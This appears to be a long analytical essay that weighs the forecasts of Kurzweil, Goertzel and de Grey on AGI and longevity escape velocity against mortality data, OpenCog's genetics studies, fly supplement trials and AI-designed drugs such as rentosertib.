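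His definition of human-level AI is harder to meet. In 2001 he included musical and artistic talent, creativity, responding properly to emotion and "physically moving through the world". As of December 2026, AI systems write software, hold long conversations and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and 2029 looks cautious, if anything, for work of that kind. Machines that can do every physical job a person can do are much further off, so someone who reads "anything a human can do" literally could still expect Kurzweil's 2029 forecast to be wrong.

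Some people in the industry think the singularity has already begun. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders believe AI now drives change faster than people can keep up with. This resembles the "so rapid and so profound" growth in Kurzweil's 2001 definition. But it doesn't meet his later definition, because hardly anyone has connected their brain to a computer, and most who have are patients with paralysis.

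Others give much later dates. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, so the answers depended heavily on the wording. The first date was also thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Kurzweil recalls that experts at a Stanford conference around 1999 thought his goal would take about a hundred years.

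Quiggin republished his old review in October 2026. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) says that the review anticipated nearly all the claims people have been making lately, and that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. Kurzweil, who is 78, would be 98 by then. It is hard to tell how literally Quiggin means the 20 years, because people have said for several decades that fusion is 20 years away.

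## Goertzel's work on general AI and on ageing, 1997 to 2026

Ben Goertzel has spent nearly thirty years trying to build general AI, whereas Kurzweil mostly predicted it. Goertzel has reworked one basic design under four names (Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon), and his companies have applied parts of it to the genetics of ageing. He has advised other people who want to end ageing to work on AI too.

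### Four versions of one design

In his early 1990s book *The Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. A chess program has little intelligence by this definition, because it has one simple goal in a setting that people have simplified for it. He thought of a mind as a collection of patterns that recognise other patterns in themselves and in the world.

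*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes how Goertzel tried to turn this into software. His first programs produced nothing practical. He wondered whether they were too small, since a brain has many billions of neurons, and hoped the internet could supply the missing scale. In 1997 he co-founded the New York company that became Webmind, which planned to run huge numbers of pattern-finding agents across many computers. Goertzel says the technology of the time wasn't good enough for this. The company went bankrupt in 2001, after the dot-com crash.

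At Novamente, his next company, Goertzel kept the philosophy but gave the software a tighter structure. In 2008 he and his colleagues released an open-source version, OpenCog. They later rewrote it mostly from scratch as Hyperon so that it could run on a much larger scale. In October 2023 they still described Hyperon as in development. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel presents Hyperon as one of several ways to put his theory into practice, so the theory could be right even if Hyperon fails.

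### How AGI got its name

The people who named the field had worked together at Webmind. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, a colleague from the company, were editing a book about the field and needed a title. Shane Legg, another former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but hardly anyone had taken it up. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, came out in 2007.

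A new name was useful because "AI" no longer described the aim of Goertzel's group. The founders of AI had aimed at general intelligence in the 1950s, but when that proved harder than they expected, most researchers turned to programs for particular tasks. Goertzel helped to organise a workshop in Maryland in 2006 and a conference in Memphis in 2008, which became an annual series. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI used the term in its charter in 2018. The large AI companies adopted the name but built their systems from neural networks instead of following Goertzel's design.

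### The parts of OpenCog

The centre of OpenCog is the Atomspace, a network of knowledge that all the other parts read and change. A node can stand for a gene, a concept or the position of a robot's joint, and links record how these things are related. Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes methods from several schools of AI working together on this shared network.

Items in the network have a truth value, which usually consists of a strength and a confidence. A strength of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.1 means roughly that a statement held in 90% of cases, but there were very few cases. Items also have a level of importance, drawn from a limited supply. Those that help with a current goal gain importance and pass some on to related items. This lets the program concentrate on a small part of a very large store.

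A reasoning engine, Probabilistic Logic Networks, derives new links from existing ones and works out how strongly to believe them. Goertzel, in *Advanced AI for Longevity Genomics*, an undated set of slides, gives an example from ageing research. An analysis of genetic data had suggested that a gene called LY96 is unusually active in people in their nineties. The engine looked for a reason in existing biological knowledge:

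1. A database links high activity of another gene, TBK1, to longer life. The example gives this link a strength of 0.3.
2. A standard catalogue of gene functions puts LY96 in 25 categories and TBK1 in 34. They share ten categories, most of them related to immunity, and the engine rates their similarity at about 0.20.
3. The engine turns this similarity into a link from high LY96 activity to high TBK1 activity, with a strength of 0.327.
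4. It combines the links to estimate how strongly high LY96 activity implies long life.

The last step uses a formula for deduction. If A implies B with strength s_AB, and B implies C with strength s_BC, then

s_AC = s_AB · s_BC + (1 − s_AB) · (s_C − s_B · s_BC) / (1 − s_B)

where s_B and s_C measure how common B and C are in general. The first term covers the cases of A that are also cases of B. The second covers the remaining cases and assumes that they are as likely to be C as anything else that isn't B. With s_AB = 0.327, s_BC = 0.3, s_B = 0.2 and s_C = 0.15, the result is 0.174.

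This is a very small gain. In the example, the general probability of long life is 15 per cent, and finding that someone's LY96 is highly active would raise the estimate to about 17 per cent. The engine also couldn't yet choose its own steps reliably, a problem listed in the slides as the next big challenge. It still needed a person to pick out the relevant facts and the order in which to combine them, so it was some way from being an artificial scientist.

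OpenCog's third main part, MOSES, learns by evolution. It starts with a small program, such as a rule for sorting patients into two groups, and makes many slightly altered copies. It keeps the copies that sort the training examples best, simplifies them and repeats the process. *Durkheim Project Data Analysis Report* (2013) describes using MOSES on the words in patients' records. Because a single rule can be unreliable, the final decision is a majority vote among many rules.

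Goertzel hopes for "cognitive synergy", in which each method helps the others when they get stuck. For example, MOSES might find a rule in genetic data without showing why it works, and the reasoning engine could compare the rule with known biology. Hyperon adds a programming language called MeTTa. As *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting* (2021) explains, programs in MeTTa are part of the network, so the system could in principle examine and rewrite its own methods.

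The Hyperon team argued in 2023 that large language models alone would not reach human-level AGI, and planned to include them as one component of a larger system. Systems built around language models have improved quickly since then, and no version of OpenCog has matched their range of tasks. But developers now often connect these models to proof checkers, search tools and memory stores, which is a little closer to Goertzel's idea of combining several methods.

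### Why ageing might need more than pattern-finding

In the Lifespan Research Institute's 2025 interview *Rejuve.AI*, Goertzel argues that the shortage of biological data is a reason to use AI that can reason as well as find patterns. A language model can learn what a sentence means because it has seen many variations of it. Human bodies are so complicated and so different from one another that even all the world's medical records would be a small sample. A program that only looks for patterns in a sample that small is likely to find many accidental ones. A program that can also reason might reject some of them because they conflict with what biologists know about cells.

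Goertzel's view of ageing largely follows that of the biologist Michael Rose, who bred the long-lived flies. Rose argues that evolution adapts an animal to each stage of its life, and that because most genes have several functions, an adaptation that helps at thirty may do harm at fifty. These conflicts build up until an age that few ancestors reached, after which the yearly risk of dying stops rising. If Rose is right, ageing is not caused by a short list of faulty genes that a pattern-finding program could identify. Goertzel compares the most influential genes to leading politicians in a democracy, because changing what they do would not necessarily transform the country.

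DeepMind's AlphaFold is a partial counterexample. This neural network learned to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. But it learned from a public collection of well over 100,000 measured structures, and nobody has comparable data on how whole bodies age. This suggests that collecting more data could help at least as much as adding a reasoning engine, and Goertzel has tried to do both.

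### Biomind and the genes of the very old

Goertzel created Biomind in 2002, as an offshoot of Novamente, to apply AI to genetics. Its journal articles concern particular diseases. One from 2005 was about mutations in Parkinson's disease. In 2006 Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues published *Combinations of single nucleotide polymorphisms in neuroendocrine effector and receptor genes*, a study of chronic fatigue syndrome. They searched the genetic profiles of 43 patients and 58 other people for combinations of variants that would distinguish the two groups.

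The rules reached an accuracy of 76.3 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for labelling everyone as healthy, and the best of them recognised 28 of the 43 patients. With only 101 people and many possible combinations, some of the improvement may have been luck. The method was an ordinary search for rules and did not involve general AI. Huang, Hsu and Lin (2009) applied three standard machine learning methods to the same problem in *A comparison of classification methods for predicting Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*.

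According to the longevity slides, Goertzel and his colleague Mike Duncan ran MOSES on the genomes of 783 people aged 80 and over, about half of them healthy and half chronically ill. The rules it produced correctly classified 85 per cent of the people left out of the training. But each rule used about 130 genetic variants on average, so the rules were hardly easier for a biologist to interpret than a neural network.

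The researchers then compared 17 people aged 110 or over with 230 healthy women from the first group. Five rules separated the two groups perfectly. This result is probably misleading, because the genomes of the oldest people came from Stanford and the others came from Scripps, a research institute in California. The Stanford genomes also had almost 30 per cent more variants each. If the two institutions had processed the DNA differently, the rules could have separated the genomes by institution rather than by age. One rule used a single variant that is very rare in large reference collections. The variant might help people live to 110, but a difference in processing seems a more likely explanation.

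### Long-lived flies and a herbal supplement

Biomind's best-known project used data from Genescient, the company that took over Rose's flies. Its programs picked out the genes whose activity best distinguished the long-lived flies from ordinary ones, and Goertzel's team looked up which drugs and supplements affect those genes. In 2010 he reported that every supplement at the top of the list was already suspected of keeping people healthy, which he thought suggested the research was on the right track. The match may also reflect the databases, which contain more links for substances that researchers have already studied. He had not yet published the results, and the company kept the list of drugs secret.

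*Herbal Supplement Extends Life Span Under Some Environmental Conditions* (Villeponteau, Matsagas and colleagues, 2015) reports a later trial of one of Genescient's supplements on flies. Goertzel was not an author. The researchers say they chose four herbal extracts based on traditional medicine, published research on genes and their own preliminary tests. They tested flies in several kinds of housing at Genescient's laboratory in California, and a separate group in Alabama repeated the test.

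| Test | Mean life without the supplement | Mean life with the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Large cages, California | 37.6 days | 56.1 days, or 47.6 if started on day 36 |
| Vials, one sex only, California | About 25 days | About 36 days |
| Vials, one sex only, Alabama | About 68 days for the same strain | No significant difference across all the flies tested |

In the California cages, the longest-lived 5 per cent of flies survived about 50 days without the supplement and about 120 days with it. But untreated flies in Alabama lived longer on average than treated flies in California. The California laboratory kept its lights on day and night, which disturbs a fly's body clock and can shorten its life. The supplement may therefore have protected the flies from poor conditions without doing much to slow ageing. According to the study, conclusions about people should wait for results from mice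 or human trials.

Med-Tech World's *The Death of Death* (2022), which covered a new partnership between Genescient and two of Goertzel's organisations, was more enthusiastic about the fly research. According to the article, he and his colleagues had discovered about a decade earlier how to double the lives of middle-aged flies with supplements. This may refer to the research behind the 2015 trial. If so, only the maximum lifespan doubled, in one laboratory, while the average lifespan of flies that began treatment in middle age rose by 27 per cent.

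Claims about how long the flies live also depend on which ordinary flies they are compared with. *Methuselah Flies Project*, a page by Goertzel's company Rejuve, lists lifespans of 30 days for ordinary flies, 75 days for one long-lived line and 150 days for another, which is five times the normal lifespan. But ordinary flies lived for about 68 days in Alabama. The long-lived lines might live longer there too, but the ratio between the two lifespans could be quite different.

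In the 2025 interview, Goertzel also said that tests on flies and then on people had found compounds that could "roll back moderate or mild Alzheimer's". He did not name a trial, and an interview is not enough evidence for such a major medical discovery.

### Rejuve

Goertzel is using Rejuve to try to collect the human data he thinks AI will need. CryptoNewz's *How Rejuve is Using AI and Blockchain to Improve Health and Longevity* says he founded the company in 2018 and it released a test version of its app in 2022. The full app followed in March 2025. According to The Cryptonomist's *Earn tokens while improving your health* (2025), it can handle more than 300 biomarkers, or measurable signs of health. Users enter medical and lifestyle information, connect wearable devices and receive RJV, a cryptocurrency token, for sharing their data.

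Goertzel wants to add trials that users run themselves. A group might agree to try a diet or supplement and record the same measurements, and an AI could suggest what to test next. He also hopes to build a computer simulation of the whole body as it ages. For now, the app's best-known feature is an estimate of the user's biological age, which the company developed using about 150 variables from an American health survey. Jasmine Smith, the chief executive, prefers to call it a calculator rather than a biological clock, and acknowledges that there is no clinical standard for measuring biological age. Goertzel adds that most users can supply only a few of these measurements, which makes the estimate less certain.

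The token is a weak incentive to share data. FX Empire's *Rejuve.AI (RJV) Profile & Statistics* put the total value of tokens in circulation at about $582,000 in April 2026, when 1,000 tokens were worth just over a dollar. People who share their data for so little are likely to be longevity enthusiasts, and they may differ from other people in diet, exercise and income. Rejuve hopes to include more women and minorities than existing databases do, but wider recruitment would not remove this bias.

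Lifespan Research Institute's *Rejuve.AI Launches International Longevity Research Database*, a company announcement, describes the first registered study group, which enrolled through a competition in Honduras in February and March 2026. Rejuve planned to track the participants' biomarkers over time. The announcement reports no discoveries about ageing.

Goertzel's main idea, an Artificial Biologist with general intelligence, remains untested because nobody has built one. According to the longevity slides, only two of OpenCog's methods, MOSES and the reasoning engine, had been used on genetic data at that point. The published studies show what fairly conventional data analysis can do with small samples.

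### Cosmism and the differences with Kurzweil

Goertzel set out his wider philosophy in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). He took the name from the Russian Cosmists, among them Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted science to conquer death. Goertzel's ethics centres on joy, growth and choice. The book also includes a list of predictions, written mostly by the futurist Giulio Prisco, that people will merge with technology, upload their minds and eventually use science to bring back the dead. The last prediction is essentially Fedorov's. Nobody knows how to recover the information in a brain that has decayed, so there is much less reason to expect resurrection than better medicine.

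Goertzel values growth, which complicates the wish to live forever. In his later work, he adopted the philosopher David Weinbaum's idea that an intelligent system tries both to preserve itself and to become something beyond itself. Over a very long life, such a system could change so much that its original self is lost, a problem Vinge raised in 1993. This change is easier to accept under Goertzel's philosophy than under one whose main aim is to preserve the present self.

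Goertzel and Kurzweil both think of a person as a pattern that could continue in a different material. They disagree about whether AI should copy the brain. Kurzweil expected it to, but Goertzel's Hyperon borrows ideas from psychology without imitating the brain in detail, so on his approach AGI could arrive long before uploading.

Kurzweil and Goertzel also disagree about who should own AI. Kurzweil trusts the open market, whereas Goertzel has wanted decentralised control since the 1990s. In 1995 he announced that he would one day run for president on a "decentralizationist" platform. In 2017 he launched SingularityNET, a network on which developers can offer AI services for cryptocurrency. He has generally worried more about who controls AI than about AI itself harming people, which brought him into conflict with the Singularity Institute. Decentralised ownership would make it harder for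 one company to keep a cure for ageing to itself, but also harder for anyone to stop a dangerous system.

Goertzel and Kurzweil disagree most clearly about how fast AI will advance after it reaches human level. Goertzel thinks Kurzweil is roughly right to expect human-level AI around 2029, but he expects superintelligence months or a few years after that, rather than in 2045, unless the AGI slows down out of caution. They are partly talking about different events, since Kurzweil's date of 2045 refers to people merging with AI. But if Goertzel is right, superintelligence would arrive while people still had ordinary brains and bodies.

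### Ten years, if we really try

Goertzel made his most famous forecast in the title of a 2006 talk to transhumanists in Helsinki, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". His later forecasts also include dates for medical advances.

| Year | Goertzel's forecast |
|---|---|
| 2006 | A positive singularity in ten years, with enough effort |
| 2010 | Human biology "solved" in 30 to 50 years, with help from AI |
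| 2025 | AGI in two to four years, or possibly in 2026 |
| 2025 | Nearly everyone "approximately immortal", apart from accidents, by around 2035 |

The ten years ended in 2016 without AGI. That year DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, but it could only play Go. Goertzel says the condition was never met, because governments and companies put very little money into AGI. He reused the phrase as a book title in 2014. In 2025 he still complained that society spends too little on AGI and longevity and too much on "destruction and selling useless junk".

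Goertzel's point about money is fair for 2006, when few institutions would fund AGI under that name. Companies have since spent enormous sums, and AI has improved much faster. But they spent most of the money on neural networks, so their progress doesn't show that OpenCog would have succeeded with the same support. He also says that earlier AI researchers had too little computing power and data. If that was still true in the years after 2006, trying harder might not have been enough.

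In Goertzel's latest optimistic forecast, AGI arrives in 2029, then moves towards superintelligence, and needs about five years to solve ageing and set up gene therapy clinics. This leaves little time for medical development, since a single new drug often takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to patients. Goertzel accepts that an AGI "isn't magic" and that people would want safety tests even if it designed an anti-ageing pill.

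He allows that he may be wrong about when AGI will arrive. If it takes until 2040, he expects less advanced AI to use the data from Rejuve and other sources to make progress against ageing in the meantime. AGI can use the same data if it comes sooner, so his advice to start collecting data now is sensible on either timetable, provided the data is good enough.

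## Longevity escape velocity, 2004 to 2026

Goertzel's forecast for 2035 and Kurzweil's for 2032 both depend on medicine reaching longevity escape velocity. Aubrey de Grey made the best-known argument for it in 2004, and his argument did not involve AI.

### Repairing damage in stages

In 2004, several leading gerontologists were looking for drugs that would imitate a low-calorie diet, which lengthens the lives of mice, dogs and many other animals. They hoped to extend human lifespan by 20 or 30 per cent and thought no treatment would add much more. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, agreed that these drugs had limited potential because they would only slow the build-up of damage in the body. He wanted to repair the damage instead. His seven categories of damage include lost cells, waste that collects inside and around cells, and mutations that can lead to cancer.

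De Grey estimated that a first therapy adding 30 per cent to healthy life would give its users about 20 more years, and that scientists could use those years to develop a better one. An example with invented figures shows how partial repair could be enough. Suppose a body gains one unit of damage a year and 90 units are fatal. A 60-year-old woman takes a therapy that removes half the kinds of damage, so she drops from 60 units to 30. At 90 she is back at 60 units, and the same therapy would now remove only 15 of them because it can't repair the rest. But if scientists have meanwhile learned to remove three quarters of the kinds of damage, she drops to 22.5 units, which is less than she had after her treatment at 60.

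De Grey compared this to walking off a cliff with a jet pack. A weak jet only delays the landing, but a strong enough one carries the person upward. People who are already frail when they get the first therapies will probably die before the next ones arrive. He calculated that if death rates at every age fell by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

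He thought effective therapies for people were at least 25 years away and might take 100. He was more optimistic about mice, and thought that with about $100 million a year, scientists had a high probability of tripling the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years. He expected this result to cause "pandemonium", as people avoided dangerous jobs and demanded the treatment. By 2014, the research had not received that much funding, and no one had achieved the result in mice.

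In 2007 de Grey and Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, published a computer model in the journal AGE to test the argument. In the model, the side effects of metabolism cause several kinds of damage, which interact and eventually cause death. After checking that the model produced a realistic spread of ages at death, they added therapies that removed some of the damage and improved over time. Once the therapies were effective enough, a rate of improvement that de Grey and Phoenix considered plausible was sufficient to extend life indefinitely. The simulation supports the logic of the argument, but it is not evidence that the therapies will work or keep improving, because it assumes both.

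### The Methuselarity

De Grey called the threshold the "Methuselarity", after the biblical Methuselah, who lived to 969. Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine* (2009) quotes him as saying that someone else had suggested the name and that the idea was similar to the singularity "though subtly different". He explained the difference that year in a talk at the Singularity Summit in New York, which The New Atlantis (2009) covered.

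The singularity depends on technology improving faster and faster. After the Methuselarity, by contrast, the therapies can improve more and more slowly and people will still stay healthy. The invented example shows why. Let f be the fraction of damage that the best therapies can't repair. A person aged t then carries f × t units after treatment. To keep this at a fixed level L, the therapies must satisfy

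f = L / t

so f has to shrink by a fraction of about 1/t each year. That is 1.7 per cent a year at age 60, 0.8 per cent at 120 and only 0.1 per cent at 1,000.

This makes de Grey's argument less vulnerable than Kurzweil's to Hanson's objection that people make the easy improvements first. Medicine could keep up despite diminishing returns, as long as progress didn't slow faster than the required rate did. But the example assumes that no new kind of damage appears at ages nobody has yet reached. De Grey expected researchers to foresee such problems and solve them in time, which is hard to guarantee for a body older than any doctors have examined.

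The argument doesn't need AGI. In Futurismic's *Aubrey de Grey on the Singularity*, de Grey says he is "not at all convinced" that machines could improve themselves in the way an intelligence explosion requires. He nevertheless advised the Singularity Institute and spoke at its 2006 summit, as IEET's *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007) records. The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov separated life extension from the Singularity more sharply. He expected people to live for centuries but thought this had "very little, if anything, to do with the Singularity", as quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity*.

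AI mainly affects when the therapies would arrive. De Grey's range of 25 to 100 years, counted from 2004, runs from 2029 to 2104. Someone who was 50 in 2004 would need the therapies to arrive near the start of that range, and Kurzweil relies on AI to make that happen.

### How fast death rates would have to fall

Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, points out that a weaker version of this process is already familiar. A child of the 1950s might have escaped polio thanks to a new vaccine, avoided a heart attack later with statins, and lived long enough to receive a cancer treatment from the 2020s. Steele estimates that people now gain a couple of months of life expectancy for each year they live.

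Kurzweil's recent estimate is that people gain five months of life expectancy for each year they live. Someone with 30 years left would lose a net seven months per year, so those 30 years would last about 51 (360 months ÷ 7). A 50-year-old who expected to die at 80 would die at about 101. That is a large increase, but it is still far from escape velocity, because remaining life expectancy stops shrinking only when the gain reaches 12 months per year.

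The yearly risk of death is a more revealing measure. The biologist Uri Alon describes how accumulating damage makes this risk rise exponentially with age in *Molecular Systems Biology at 20*, a 2025 collection of essays. Demographers call this pattern the Gompertz rule. For adults in rich countries, the risk rises by about 9 per cent with each year of age, so it doubles roughly every eight years.

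Suppose medicine cuts the risk at every age by a fraction c each year. As people get a year older, their own risk is multiplied by

1.09 × (1 − c)

and it stays level only if c is about 0.083, or 8.3 per cent. De Grey's figure of 10 per cent comes from the same reasoning with a slightly steeper rise. A single cut of 8.3 per cent would give every 61-year-old the risk that 60-year-olds had the year before. The cut would have to be repeated every year.

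Measured progress has been much slower. In a 2024 study in Nature Aging, S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, and his colleagues examined death rates between 1990 and 2019. According to 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, a Ukrainian report on the dispute, life expectancy in eight very long-lived countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period, or 2.7 months a year. In the United States it rose from 75.4 to 78.8 years, or 1.4 months a year.

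The table converts each pace into the other measures. The last column is approximate because it assumes that risk falls equally at all ages.

| Pace | Months gained per year | How long 30 years would last | Yearly fall in the risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990–2019 | 1.4 | 34 years | 1.0% |
| Eight long-lived countries and Hong Kong, 1990–2019 | 2.7 | 39 years | 1.9% |
| Kurzweil's estimate in 2024 | 4 | 45 years | 2.8% |
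| Kurzweil's estimate in 2026 | 5 | 51 years | 3.5% |
| Escape velocity | 12 | Indefinitely | 8.3% |

The age-adjusted American death rate fell by about 0.9 per cent a year over the same period, which agrees well with the first row. Reaching escape velocity would require progress about four times as fast as in the longest-lived countries, and eight or nine times as fast as in the United States.

Reaching escape velocity would also help some people much more than others. If medicine held someone's risk of death at 1 per cent a year, that person would live another 100 years on average. At 10 per cent a year, roughly the risk for an American man in his mid-eighties, the average would be ten years. Kurzweil will be 84 in 2032, so holding his risk steady from then on would probably not get him to the singularity in 2045. He would need treatments that made him biologically younger.

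De Grey's therapies are supposed to do this, and they could also make the later steps easier. If a therapy removed half of all new damage, the risk might rise by only 4 or 5 per cent with each year of age, and medicine would need to cut it by only about that much each year. So far there is little sign of such slowing. *Life extension via genetic/drug interventions occurs by delaying the onset of aging* (Phillips, Sedore and colleagues, 2024) analysed four genetic and three chemical interventions that lengthen life, and found that they postponed the start of ageing without slowing it once it had begun. Postponement is valuable, but it can't be repeated unless each new treatment adds a further delay.

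### Kurzweil's months and dates

Kurzweil's estimate of how much life expectancy people gain each year has changed little in 25 years, even though he says the gain is growing exponentially. In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, he said the gain was almost half a year. He told Science Friday in 2024 that it was about four months, and Business Today (2026) reported about five.

Ray Kurzweil said at a conference in Barcelona in March 2025 that people who are diligent about their health regain "as much as four months" each year (transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*). Limiting the claim to diligent people makes it easier to defend but less useful as evidence of a trend. Giving up smoking or starting to exercise adds years to a person's life expectancy, but only once. For a diligent person to regain four months every year, medicine has to keep improving.

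The measured gains in the table are also gains at birth, so they partly reflect medicine's success in saving children and young adults. For Americans who had already reached 65, remaining life expectancy rose by about 2.4 years between 1990 and 2019, or one month a year. This rate, a quarter of Kurzweil's lower estimate, is more relevant to most of the people hoping to reach escape velocity in time.

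Kurzweil's forecast requires the annual gain in life expectancy to double about every five years, from four months in 2024 to twelve in 2032. The gain had not been growing that fast before 2024. Doubling at that rate would imply gains of only one month a year in 2014 and about a week a year in 2004, but gains in earlier decades were as large as in 2024, and often larger. The forecast therefore depends on a break with the past, which Kurzweil expects AI to cause.

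He has expected such a break before. In Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology*, from about 2006, he gave examples to support his claim that biology was becoming an information technology. Mice with one gene switched off in their fat cells ate a lot, stayed thin and lived almost 20 per cent longer. Pfizer was spending a record $1 billion on late-stage trials of torcetrapib, a drug designed to raise "good" cholesterol. The drug did so, but Pfizer stopped the main trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying with it than without it. Although the designers had understood how torcetrapib would affect one enzyme, a large human trial was still needed to find out how it would affect patients.

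In 2009 Kurzweil and Terry Grossman published a second health book. KurzweilAI's *New health book, TRANSCEND, by Kurzweil and Grossman published* (2009) quotes Kurzweil's prediction that ways to reprogram people's genes were "only ten to fifteen years away". Doctors now edit genes, and Steele describes a recent trial in which a gene editor sharply lowered patients' cholesterol. But no gene therapy reprograms ageing in general.

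Kurzweil's dates for escape velocity have moved further. GeekWire quotes a 2016 Playboy interview in which he named a year. He has since repeated the forecast often, including in a lecture covered by MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) and in remarks that Gefen discusses in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026).

| When he said it | When people would gain a full year each year | Source |
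|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Within ten years, so by 2011 | His essay on accelerating returns |
| About 2006 | Within 15 years, so by about 2021 | Scientific American |
| 2016 | Around 2029 | GeekWire |
| 2024 | Around 2030, for the most diligent | Fortune |
| June 2024 | Between 2029 and 2035 | Science Friday |
| March 2025 | Around 2032 | *Ray Kurzweil* |
| October 2025 | Roughly 2032, starting with the most diligent | MIT SHASS |
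| June and July 2026 | 2032 | Business Today; Gefen |

Kurzweil's first two forecasts of escape velocity were wrong. His predicted date has moved by only about three years since 2016, so he hasn't simply kept it a fixed distance away. His forecast of AGI in 2029 has come to look more plausible, and he can argue that the earlier escape velocity dates were too soon because the AI wasn't ready. But he didn't make those forecasts conditional on AGI. When he predicted that escape velocity would arrive by 2011, he already expected AGI in 2029.

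### Objections from biologists and demographers

Biologists attacked de Grey's programme soon after he proposed it. In November 2005 Huber Warner and 27 other researchers wrote in EMBO Reports that none of his therapies had been shown to lengthen the life of any organism. They thought each proposal was extremely optimistic given how little biologists knew. They wrote that the idea that the whole programme could make old people young within their lifetimes commanded "no respect at all" among informed scientists.

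De Grey replied in the same journal with "Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology". He argued that his critics were experts in how ageing works, whereas his plan was an engineering project that drew on fields such as stem cell research. A mechanic can repair a car without a complete theory of rust, but other mechanics have already repaired cars successfully, and de Grey had no comparable success in treating ageing to point to.

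Technology Review offered $20,000 to anyone who could show that de Grey's plan was too wrong to deserve serious debate, and in 2006 the judges decided that nobody had. They called the plan speculative but not "demonstrably wrong". *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006) rejected this verdict and called the plan "stereotypical pseudoscience" that contradicted generally accepted evidence. The contest set de Grey a very low standard, since an idea can be worth debating and still be very unlikely to work.

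Later experiments supported one part of his plan. He had proposed removing senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and release substances that harm nearby cells. In 2018 Ming Xu and colleagues gave old mice two drugs that kill senescent cells. From the start of treatment, the mice lived 36 per cent longer than untreated mice. This answers the complaint that none of his therapies had worked in any organism, but it is far short of his own milestone of tripling the remaining lives of middle-aged mice, an increase of 200 per cent.

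*SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, a 2025 paper, treats de Grey's programme as one of two leading frameworks for studying ageing as many processes at once. The other, the "hallmarks of aging", classifies processes that biologists already study. The programme has therefore gained some respectability since 2005, mostly as a way of organising research, but his timetable has not gained the same acceptance.

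Demographers have concentrated on the trend in life expectancy. Olshansky, who calls longevity escape velocity "voodoo demography", found in a 2024 study that gains had mostly slowed since 1990, because each extra year required a larger reduction in deaths than the last. Saving a child can add 80 years to a life, but curing an 85-year-old's cancer adds only a few, since heart disease or dementia is likely to follow. The study concluded that at most about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men in the populations it examined were likely to reach 100.

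Earlier forecasts were much higher. A 2009 report in the Lancet predicted that more than half of babies born at the time would live to 100. Kurzweil dismissed that estimate as "absurd" because he expected them to live far longer, according to The Washington Times (2009).

In a 2025 study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas used six methods to forecast life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast a rise of only about two and a half to three and a half months per birth year, and they forecast that no generation in the study would live to 100 on average.

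The older figure is close to what Kurzweil says people regain today. But it compares people born in different years, and much of the increase came from children surviving infections. Someone who is already an adult can't benefit from further drops in infant mortality. More than half of the forecast slowdown comes from deaths under the age of five, which are now so rare in rich countries that preventing more of them would add little to life expectancy.

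Neither study shows that radical life extension is impossible, because both project from the deaths of people who had no therapy to repair ageing. Olshansky's conclusion explicitly makes an exception for such a therapy, and he supports research on slowing biological ageing. His 2017 essay *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?* argues that treating one disease at a time now adds only a little life, often with frailty, at a high price. De Grey agrees with him on that point, but they disagree about how likely a breakthrough is. Death records can't settle that disagreement, but they do rule out the claim that medicine is already approaching escape velocity on its present course.

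### Drugs found with AI and trials of ageing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, which would be a speed-up of at least fivefold. Five times the recent gain in life expectancy in the longest-lived countries would be 13.5 months a year, just above escape velocity, but five times the American gain would be only seven months. Even on Amodei's forecast, reaching escape velocity depends on which past trend AI speeds up and on whether faster research leads to longer lives at the same rate as before.

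The most advanced test so far is of rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mainly affects older people. The company's AI helped to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, patients on the largest single dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

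Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large comparison that regulators usually require before approving a drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. The company says it went from choosing the target to selecting a molecule in about 18 months. Human trials began in 2022, so they will have taken about eight years if the drug reaches patients in 2030. AI greatly shortened the early research, which was already the shorter part of the process.

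If the trial succeeds, it will show that AI can help find a useful drug for a disease of old age, but not that the drug slows ageing. Insilico has linked TNIK to several processes involved in ageing, but the drug could improve patients' breathing without slowing the ageing of their hearts and brains.

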